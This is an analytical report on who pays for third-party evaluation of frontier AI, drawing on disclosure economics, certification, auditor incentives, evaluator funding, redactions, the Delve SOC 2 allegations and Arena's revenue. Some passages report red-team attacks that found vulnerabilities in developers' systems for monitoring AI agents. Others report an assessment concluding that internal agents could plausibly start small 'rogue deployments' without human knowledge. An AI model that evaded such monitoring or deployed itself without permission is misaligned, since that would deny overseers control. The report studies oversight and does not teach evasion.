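
Because the developer can now hide bad results, it buys the test and expects to be $700,000 better off. Nobody would buy the test without that right.

Whether the developer buys the test depends as much on its confidence that the model will pass as on the publication rule. If the result must be published, the developer buys only if it puts the chance of passing above about 92 per cent. If it can suppress a failure, it buys if it puts the chance above two-thirds. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent or less, it will not buy the test under either rule.

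*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that the problem is general. In its model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. A firm that must publish whatever it learns has less reason to find out, so compulsory publication leads to less testing. Either compulsory or voluntary publication can be better for society. Good news persuades people to buy a product that is safer than they thought, and bad news stops them from buying one that is more dangerous. When firms may stay silent, the public gets more of the good news, but firms hide the bad.

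In our example, that loss could be large, because the $7 million is the value of a result everyone can see. If most of that value comes from people protecting themselves after learning of a failure, a test whose failures stay hidden will provide little of it. The developer may repair the fault, but the ten firms will not know they were exposed to it.

A government could avoid the problem by ordering firms to run the right tests and publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. They point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

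The government can take a middle course between full publication and full secrecy by punishing firms that it catches hiding results. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. Suppose that in our example a hidden failure comes to light with probability *q*, and costs the developer $10 million if it does. After paying for the test, the developer expects to gain $700,000 − *q* × $1 million, so it still buys the test if *q* is below 70 per cent.

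Making an honest failure less expensive would also help. Suppose the evaluator gave the developer time to repair the fault before publishing, and this reduced the cost of a failure from $10 million to $6 million. The developer would then expect to gain $2.1 million from the test and would buy it even if publication were compulsory. The public would still learn of the failure, but later.

### When silence looks like failure

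The developer in our example can hide a failure without penalty because its customers don't treat silence as a bad sign. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that customers should. Their argument, which Dranove and Jin summarise, implies that good sellers will publish their results even if no law requires it, and that this will expose the rest.

Suppose four developers sell models that fully informed customers would value at $9 million, $7 million, $5 million and $3 million. Customers know these values but cannot tell which model is which, so they offer the average, $6 million, for any of them. The developer of the best model publishes its evaluation results and gets $9 million. The average value of the other three is $5 million, so the developer with the $7 million model publishes too. That lowers the average to $4 million, and the developer with the $5 million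 model also publishes. Customers can then work out that the only developer that hasn't published has the worst model. Economists call this unravelling.

If customers treated silence as failure, the right to suppress a failure would be worthless, because saying nothing would cost the developer the same $10 million as publishing the failure. A developer that declined the test would also have no result to show, so it would lose $10 million too. It would do better to spend $2 million on a test that brings in $1.7 million on average, and lose $300,000. Much milder suspicion would be enough, because even with compulsory publication the developer would buy the test if having no result to show would cost it more than $300,000 in sales.

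Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling. Several fit AI poorly, including that sellers already know the quality of their products and can prove it for free. A developer that must spend $2 million to learn its product's quality may be silent because it has no result to report. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) compare such a seller to a PhD student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. If the student never mentions the paper, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected it, has yet to reply or never received it.

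For example, suppose that ten of 100 developers have a faulty model, and that half of the developers test, including five of those ten. The 45 that pass publish the result, and the five that fail say nothing. Together with the 50 that did not test, that makes 55 silent developers, ten of which have a faulty model. Silence therefore raises a customer's estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 18 per cent, whereas it would raise it to 100 per cent if everyone tested. If sales fell in proportion to this increase, silence would cost a developer about $900,000 instead of $10 million.

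A law that requires developers to publish test results can make silence look even less suspicious, because customers can assume that a silent developer has not tested. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that when firms have some idea of their own risk, choosing not to test suggests that a firm's product is worse than average. AI developers run their own tests before they release a model, so customers have some reason to wonder why a developer turned down an outside test.

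DeMarzo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the $3 million that our developer expects to earn from passing. In their model, customers already account for the odds of passing, so the gains from passing and the losses from failing cancel out on average. No seller therefore pays for a test if customers can see whether the seller took it. With a 90 per cent chance of passing and a $10 million loss from failing, a pass could add only about $1.1 million, because 0.9 × $1.1 million is roughly 0.1 × $10 million. The developer would then refuse a $2 million test even if it were allowed to hide a failure. To be worth $3 million, a pass would have to do more than confirm what customers already thought likely; it might, for example, win over hospitals or banks that will not buy an uncertified model at all.

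Customers may also draw the wrong conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory games in which some players had private information that they could reveal or withhold. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Customers can get repeated feedback about common faults, such as a model writing buggy code, but they get little about a fault that causes one disaster in ten years.

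Even a developer with a good result may not publish it. Dranove and Jin observe that all cigarette makers, including those whose cigarettes may be less harmful, have been reluctant to publish evidence of long-term harm because it would put people off smoking altogether. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to advertise that its model is the least likely to help a poisoner. Dranove and Jin add that a seller with a high score today may fear having to publish a lower one later. This is a real concern for companies that release several models a year.

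Unravelling works because customers pay less for a product that may be worse for them, so it is also limited when the harm falls on other people. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital that has never used it, the model's customers lose nothing. They may therefore see no reason to pay less, even if they understand what the developer's silence means.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier decides how much to disclose about what it certifies, and it may earn more by disclosing less. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier whose clients know their own quality. Lizzeri found that in a range of cases the certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

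In the example of the four developers, suppose that the only certifier sets a standard that all four models meet. A customer who sees a certificate learns nothing from it and offers the average, $6 million. But if everyone is expected to have a certificate, customers may assume that a developer without one has the worst model, and offer it $3 million. Each developer will therefore pay almost $3 million for a certificate, including the developer of the best model, which has no other way to prove its quality. The certifier collects nearly $12 million in total.

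The evaluator would earn less by publishing exact scores. The developer of the worst model would not pay to have its quality revealed, and a fee low enough to attract the developer of the third-best model would bring in less from the top two. If the evaluator charged everyone the same fee, it could collect at most $6 million, either from two developers at $3 million each or from three at $2 million each.

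This result depends on customers assuming the worst about anyone without a certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues reach the less extreme conclusion that a certificate does reveal something, by allowing for tests that sometimes give no usable result or that some sellers can't afford. Customers then have an innocent explanation for a missing certificate. The certifier can charge more if poor sellers fail, because those sellers stay silent about it and customers will then pay less to anyone without a certificate.

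However, DeMarzo and colleagues expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate, with a pass mark that is too low. A seller gains by distinguishing itself from sellers who disclose no result, and finer grades above the pass mark do not help it do that. They calculate that a regulator could make certificates more informative by raising the minimum standard, which would also reduce spending on tests because fewer sellers would take them. Letting a monopolist choose the standard raises it slightly, but in their numerical example the monopolist's fee reduces the share of sellers who take the test from 47 to 30 per cent.

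American energy labels fit the theory. As *Coarse Grades* describes, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use. The EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory on large appliances, gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. A voluntary AI safety certificate would probably look more like Energy Star.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But Dranove and Jin cite research showing that competition lets sellers shop around for a favourable result, which makes evaluators more tempted to please their clients. They explain that shopping around can mislead customers even when every certifier is honest, because a seller can commission several ratings and publish only the best.

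### Paying auditors to be careful

If the law required every developer to hire an evaluator, developers could no longer decline a test they might fail, but the law would not ensure that the tests were any good. Bova and colleagues examine this problem in a model where every AI company must hire a licensed private auditor before deploying an advanced system.

Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, an auditor that invests catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't never catches any. The companies are racing to bring a new capability to market. A company that neglects safety works one and a half times as fast as a safe one, but runs a 60 per cent risk of a disaster. If its auditor catches it, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide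 how to behave. The interesting case is a company that behaves safely only when its auditor is good.

Bova and colleagues assume that a careful auditor's extra costs exceed anything it can earn from clients, so its profit is −1, against 0 for a careless auditor. They compare ways for the government to make up the difference when it can't tell careful auditors from careless ones. With a payment of 1.2 units, auditors who face companies of this kind earn the following profits.

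| What the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 to every auditor, withdrawn if it missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment does not help, because careless auditors receive it too. The bounty pays only for results, but it fails to reward careful auditing. A careful auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounty. When Bova and colleagues simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that copied their more successful peers, the bounty had almost no effect. Auditors stopped investing, and companies went back to cutting corners.

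The payment that the government can withdraw works much better, because it rewards an auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour. It must be larger than the gap in profit between careful and careless auditors, which is 1 in this model. If careless auditors sometimes caught an unsafe company by luck, they would lose the payment less often, so the payment would have to be even larger.

In this model, good auditing loses money unless the government adds to what clients pay, even if a law guarantees auditors their customers. That result depends on a gap in profit between lenient and careful auditing, which Bova and colleagues assumed and did not estimate from any real market. They think companies would probably pay more to auditors they expect to be lenient, but they accept that some might pay extra for a prestigious auditor, or that careful audits might turn out to be cheap. In either case, the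 subsidy could be smaller or unnecessary.

The remedy also requires the government to monitor AI companies well enough to discover failures that an auditor missed, so the government still needs its own experts. In the model, the payments work less well with only about ten AI companies than with 50, and ten is closer to the real number at the frontier. And if the risk of disaster is low, careful auditing mainly slows down useful work. Bova and colleagues found that this last objection is much weaker once AI can seriously harm people outside the industry. In that case, audits are worth more to society, but an auditor's clients have no more reason to pay for them.

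### What the market would leave out

Left to itself, a market would supply tests that customers ask about and developers expect to pass. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A business that buys a model has good reason to ask whether it will make costly mistakes or leak confidential data. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a stranger's computers, or whether other people's children are becoming too attached to it. Certificates for reliability and data security would therefore be easier to sell than certificates covering misuse or social effects.

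Developers would also avoid buying tests whose outcome is in serious doubt, though these can teach people the most. In our example, a developer that puts its chance of passing below two-thirds will not buy the test, even if it can hide the result. It may still commission a private report if the repairs are worth the price, but outsiders will have to trust that it made the repairs.

An evaluator that sells certificates could fund published findings by certifying only developers who let it publish the results. Demsetz described this kind of bundling, which works as long as the certificate's value to the developer outweighs the risk of bad publicity. It will not work for a danger that no customer asks about. Suppose the $2 million test checks whether the model can be used against people who have no dealings with the developer. The ten firms gain nothing from the result, and passing wins the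 developer no new sales. If the developer paid for the test, it would lose the whole $2 million even if it could hide a failure, although the test would still be worth $4 million to the public.

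## Who pays for third-party evaluation of frontier AI today?

Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced models, carry out most evaluations themselves. They usually publish a system card with each new model, describing the model and its test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, so at most 166 came from outside, or about two per card.

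The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some of them take money from developers they help to evaluate. A few foundations, companies and governments supply much of the evaluators' funding, which is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The count is a poor measure of spending because a two-day test and a two-month investigation each count once, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose.

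Brundage and colleagues also describe a small field, in which specialised private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular work alongside a few government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Only a few developers take part, all voluntarily.

### Gifts

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Few customers ask about this kind of danger, and donors pay for most of the work. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the figure is not METR's income for those six months.

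METR says its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding programme housed at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It has not accepted money from AI companies.

METR has tightened its rule on donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company, according to its *Why donate?*. The words "at the direction of" stop an employee from giving the money to a charity and asking the charity to pass it on.

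Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, made the opposite choice. It received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and 6 per cent from employees of OpenAI, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The employees gave from their personal holdings and attached no conditions to how Transluce spent the money. The companies themselves gave it nothing.

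A gift without conditions gives the donor no right to edit a report, but the evaluator may still hope for another gift next year. Anthropic employees who still own shares in the company could also lose money if a critical report reduced its value. When Transluce evaluates OpenAI, they might instead gain from a harsh report, because OpenAI is a competitor. Transluce's policy is to disclose, when it publishes findings about a system, whether it has received funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. The policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

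Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and studies trends in AI, depends heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Those with published amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million (96 per cent) came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch's income is less concentrated than this suggests, because the list leaves out what it earns from clients.

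### Paid work for developers and governments

Epoch does paid work for the companies whose models it tests. Its list of clients and partners includes Google DeepMind and xAI, for which it evaluated models in 2025, and Anthropic, for which it ran a small pilot of a new benchmark. Epoch developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with OpenAI, and later used it to evaluate Google DeepMind's mathematical assistant. Epoch says that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes when it chooses partners, and that it discloses industry sponsorship.

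Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients. It reinvests any profit, mainly in public research. Harbour authorities paid for their lights in a similar way. But Epoch's clients can switch to another provider more easily than a ship bound for Swansea could choose another port, so the profit on each contract is unlikely to pay for much free research. The size of Epoch's grants suggests that it still needs donors for most of its work.

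Transluce's policy allows it to charge developers for evaluations, though it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. If it charges for one, it will disclose this and require the developer to do the same. Each year it will also publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers, so readers can see whether fees are replacing gifts.

Governments pay for some evaluation work, and private organisations carry out part of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models itself and also supports METR. The European AI Office, which helps to enforce the European Union's AI law, pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR describes this contract as a small part of its income. The same office and Britain's technology ministry have also paid Epoch for advice.

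Evaluators even buy from each other. Epoch built a software-engineering benchmark with METR in 2025, which suggests that some evaluators will pay for tests. When METR is the buyer, though, most of the money still comes from donors.

### Access as a second currency

To examine a frontier model properly, an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation as well as money. Anyone can pay to use a released model, and Epoch received $600,000 from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for computing. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, or to the records of how its own staff use that model, and it can refuse.

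Developers have usually given outsiders much less than this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most third-party evaluations have not included access to the developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the company's internal safeguards are adequate. Better access can produce results quickly. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research also found several.

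Access works like a payment because it gives the evaluator something valuable that it would otherwise lack. Developers charge for some of this access by the token, a short piece of text, and METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. In the earlier fundraising appeal, METR said that several developers also gave it free access for research when it was not evaluating their models, and it listed this among its conflicting incentives.

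Suppose a developer gives METR free tokens with a list price of $1 million in a year. Without them, METR would have to raise another $1 million from donors or do less work. The developer gives up less than $1 million, because serving the tokens costs it less than the list price.

When METR finds a hole in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic benefits because it can close the hole, but METR's donors have paid for the work. Epoch sets its prices to avoid subsidising developers in this way. METR refuses fees, which protects it from one source of pressure but also gives some very rich companies skilled testing for free. A donor may still think this worthwhile, since a safer AI system benefits people who have no dealings with METR or the developer.

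### What developers can keep out of a report

METR's terms of access have improved during 2026. Some earlier arrangements required it to submit certain reports to the developer for approval. In February and March, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on whether the AI agents they use internally could start "rogue deployments", in which the agents operate without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and they had no right to approve the final report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start rogue deployments on a small scale, but could not make them very hard to stop.

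In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access to the company. Anthropic now supplies six METR employees with equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR takes no money from AI companies, so its donors are presumably paying the salaries. The table compares the pilot with METR's terms at Anthropic in the autumn.

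| | Pilot with four developers, February–March 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer veto the report? | No | No |
| What could it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What could METR tell readers about redactions? | It mentioned them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |

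In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, published on the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) stressed that Anthropic could not block METR from publishing its conclusions. But even without a veto, a developer can still redact much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

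Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since any competitor would want to know which research methods work. But withholding it means readers cannot examine the main support for the conclusion. METR reduced the problem by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are but still have to trust METR about what fills them.

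Another weakness of the pilot was that any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began and left. METR offered the option partly to protect its relationships with the companies, which might not have taken part without it. The developer in our $2 million example would likewise buy a test only if it could hide a failure.

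METR was unusually open about how its need for access affected the report. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk, though an editor with no stake in the companies' goodwill might have cut the same claims. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

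A developer that dislikes a report can also refuse the evaluator access the next time, and donations cannot replace that access. A law such as Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, would make it harder for developers to refuse all evaluators, but it would not guarantee that they would invite a particular evaluator back.

### The case against the donors

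Evaluators have tried to agree on what independence requires. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, has proposed minimum conditions for third-party evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that these cover access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own test is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition. But any team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its models depends on it operationally to some degree.

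The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks rules of this kind miss the main problem. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good and has put a lot of it into AI safety. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluators, and staff move between all three. His main example is the head of Guidelight, an evaluator, who previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, one of the charitable funders.

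Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that the evaluators' money came from a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He suggests that few people would accept those evaluators as independent, however well-intentioned their staff. He judges METR by its own standard, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

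He cites links between people and organisations but gives no case in which a donor changed a finding. The comparison with oil also overlooks a difference in motive. An oil company that funds research on pollution presumably hopes for reassuring results, whereas many donors to AI safety give because they think AI may be extremely dangerous. Their money might push an evaluator towards alarm, or towards some risks and away from others. METR concentrates on loss of control, and Brundage and colleagues note that other evaluators also specialise in particular risks. If a few donors with similar worries choose which risks are evaluated, they may neglect others that customers also don't ask about, such as addiction to AI.

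But Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public will trust the evaluators, which depends partly on appearances. Readers of METR's November assessment had to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence, so anyone who suspects the donors of influencing that judgment cannot check whether the suspicion is fair.

### Publicity for developers

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay responded to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. To Gyges, the arrangement looks like a way of avoiding real oversight while appearing to welcome it.

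Gyges can quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The comparison is fair up to a point, but accountancy is a large profession, so a client can usually find another accountant. Frontier AI evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, so an equally strict rule could exclude many of the people able to do the work.

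A stronger objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, who has legal powers and whom the bank cannot dismiss. METR is free to publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, but it has no power to make the company change anything. Anthropic also gains some credibility from having evaluators in the building, whether or not it acts on what they find.

METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing this suggests that METR does not exist to flatter Anthropic. However, the disagreement was about a warning sign, and METR's overall conclusion was reassuring. We have yet to see what would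 happen if METR told the public that a model was too dangerous to use.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, offers a different defence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that evaluators should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its reasoning, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She thinks METR came close to this in its report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine".

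This is the best answer to the critics, because it would make the source of an evaluator's money matter less. If anyone can check the evidence, a sceptical evaluator will eventually expose a biased one. But this depends on developers letting evaluators publish the evidence. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic's redactions removed most of what METR had found most informative in its assessment of the company's research. Cotra had accepted that evaluators would have to work around redactions made to protect intellectual property, but these redactions removed much of the evidence her defence relies on.

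The clearest evidence of influence on METR concerns its reliance on developers for access. METR reported that its relationships with developers affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it challenged. Critics of its donors have shown connections, but not that these affected METR's work. Changing donors would not change developers' control over what METR can see and publish.

### Can gifts grow with the need?

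Van Zandt's hermit found charity too uncertain to fund a light, and evaluators face the same difficulty. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood drew on its savings to spend $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million left, enough for a little over two more years at that rate. American charities often record a multi-year grant in full when the donor promises it, so the fall in revenue may partly reflect the timing of one or two grants.

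Gifts to some evaluators have nevertheless grown fast. Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch rose from $2.0 million in 2022 to $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026, although they fell in 2024. Together with METR's $71 million, these grants show that donors can respond when AI seems more urgent, but not that gifts will keep up with evaluators' costs. Unlike the price of the hermit's fuel, those costs rise with the success of the companies under evaluation. In its earlier appeal, METR said that it competed directly with AI companies for staff and that the "skyrocketing" pay they offered limited its hiring.

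Light dues grew with trade. Most gifts to evaluators have no such link to the size of the AI industry, but two sources of money do. Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, partly so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes more important. Employees of AI companies also have more to give when their companies prosper. Both sources tie the evaluator's finances to the industry it studies. Transluce refuses to hold shares in AI developers but accepts gifts from their employees. METR refuses those gifts, which gives up a source of money that could grow along with its costs.

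Free-riding also predictably leaves evaluators dependent on a few large donors. Ten donors who each valued our $2 million test at $300,000 would have the same free-rider problem as the ten firms, whereas a single donor who valued it at $3 million would pay for it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* concludes that evaluators need a wider base of funders, which would make them less dependent on any one. But as the number of donors grows, each has more reason to let the others pay.

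## What can evaluation be tied to, so that someone pays voluntarily?

Evaluators could fund public findings the way harbour authorities funded their lights, by selling something customers want for their own reasons. Three such products already have buyers.

| What the evaluator sells | Who pays | What a non-payer goes without | What outsiders get free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate | A company whose customers ask for one | Contracts with those customers | Any improvement the company made in order to pass |
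| Private tests by the users of a public ranking | Developers and businesses that use AI | Detailed results and a promised delivery date | The ranking |
| Red-teaming, alongside security software or advice | Developers and businesses that use AI | A list of faults and help with repairs | Safer products, and whatever research the tester publishes |

### Certificates that customers demand

Before giving a software company its patient records, a hospital wants to know that the company will protect them. It seldom has the staff to inspect the company, so it may ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant compares the company's security controls with criteria set by the American accountancy profession. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Customers outside the United States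 more often ask for a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, such as who is responsible for them and how it assesses their risks. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for handling risk, but not that any particular model passed a test. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company, is closer to evaluation because it also requires technical tests of the agent.

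These certificates can benefit people who never ask for them. If the software company encrypts its records to satisfy the hospital, a small clinic that uses the same software gets the same protection. Ships bound for other ports benefit from a harbour's light in the same way.

However, the evaluator's position is weaker than a harbour authority's. The authority could turn away a ship that did not pay, but an accountant cannot stop an uncertified company from selling software. Only the hospital can do that, by refusing to sign. Both the accountant's income and the quality of the work therefore depend on what the hospital insists on.

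Suppose the hospital's contract would bring the software company $200,000 in profit. A careful examination costs $60,000 and a superficial one costs $10,000. If the hospital accepts either report, the company saves $50,000 by choosing the superficial one, and the careful accountant loses the sale. If the hospital accepts only the careful report, the company still buys it, because it still makes $140,000. Demand for certificates is enough to get companies to pay for an examination, but they will pay for a careful one only if customers can tell it from a superficial one.

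Customers can partly tell the difference, because a Type II report describes the accountant's tests and any failures they found. Companies usually show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, and everyone else sees a badge on a website. KPMG's guide *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises recipients to examine the report's scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings. This takes time and some expertise, and if 200 customers rely on the same report, each can hope that one of the others has read it closely.

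### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous group accused the start-up Delve of exploiting this inattention. Delve sells software that automates much of the preparation for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that the company faked evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. Delve denied generating reports, according to Development Corporate.

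The accusers had obtained 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. According to Cyber Matters' summary of the allegations, 493 were essentially the same document, with the same grammatical mistakes but a different company name, and all 259 Type II reports recorded no security incidents. Auditors' conclusions had allegedly been filled in before clients described their companies.

The three allegations differ in strength. Accountants reuse standard wording, so similar reports prove little by themselves, although repeated mistakes suggest that nobody read them carefully. Cyber Matters thinks it extremely unlikely that none of the 259 companies had an incident, but that depends on how common incidents are. If each company had a 5 per cent chance of a reportable incident during the period, the chance that none had one would be about one in 600,000. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 7 per cent,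 which is unlikely but not extremely so. Small companies may also fail to notice or record incidents. The allegation that conclusions were written before the evidence arrived would be the most damaging, if true, because those conclusions could not have depended on the evidence.

Whatever the truth about Delve, hundreds of companies had reports that their customers could have compared or questioned, but the similarities became known only through a leak. Each customer normally sees only its own supplier's report, which looks unremarkable until compared with another. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the case reveals a gap between what such a report states and what happens inside the supplier.

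Customers now have more reason to check their suppliers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certificates are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face legal and regulatory consequences. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), from the law firm Jackson Lewis, similarly argues that buyers' checks on suppliers must be more than a formality. But customers will look mainly for faults that could cost them money, and few will ask whether a supplier's model could help a stranger write malicious software.

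AI certificates could make it easier to see how deeply a system was examined. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and mainly assesses a particular system to one where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. A hospital could ask for level 2 without judging the auditor's methods itself, but the label would be worth little if careless auditors could also award it.

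Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A government has more reason than a hospital to insist on tests for misuse, because it must deal with the consequences if a model helps someone attack its citizens. It is also a big enough customer that a developer might accept a strict audit to win its business. Other customers would then benefit from the audit without negotiating for it.

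### A free ranking and a paid service

Arena runs the best-known public ranking of AI models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena combines the votes into a score for each model and publishes the ranking for free.

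In September 2025 LMArena began selling a service called AI Evaluations to developers and other businesses. It says buyers get a detailed analysis of how users judged their models, samples of the underlying votes and conversations, and a guaranteed delivery date. The company promised to keep its ranking free and to treat all publicly released models alike, whatever its commercial interests.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that sales of the service were running at more than $30 million a year. By June, Arena's revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to its chief executive in *$100M in eight months*. METR's donors, by comparison, committed around $71 million in six months, and that money may be spread over several years. Customers will pay for some kinds of evaluation on a scale that donors would struggle to match.

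Arena resembles a harbour authority more closely than a certifier does, because it controls what it sells. A developer that wants to know how millions of people would react to its next model cannot easily find out elsewhere. The free ranking also helps the paid service by bringing in the visitors whose votes Arena analyses and by making developers care about their scores. Arena would lose much of its business if it stopped publishing the ranking, just as a harbour would have lost ships if it had let its light go out.

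Arena's visitors also get free use of leading models in exchange for their labour, which is voting on them. Arena reports more than 82 million votes so far. An evaluator that needs a biologist to spend a month on one model has no comparable source of free labour.

Arena's income is less secure than its growth suggests. Customers pay for what they use, and the chief executive acknowledges that the revenue is not recurring (Constantin 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). A large developer could therefore stop buying without having to cancel a long contract. If one developer accounted for a fifth of sales, losing it would cost Arena $20 million a year.

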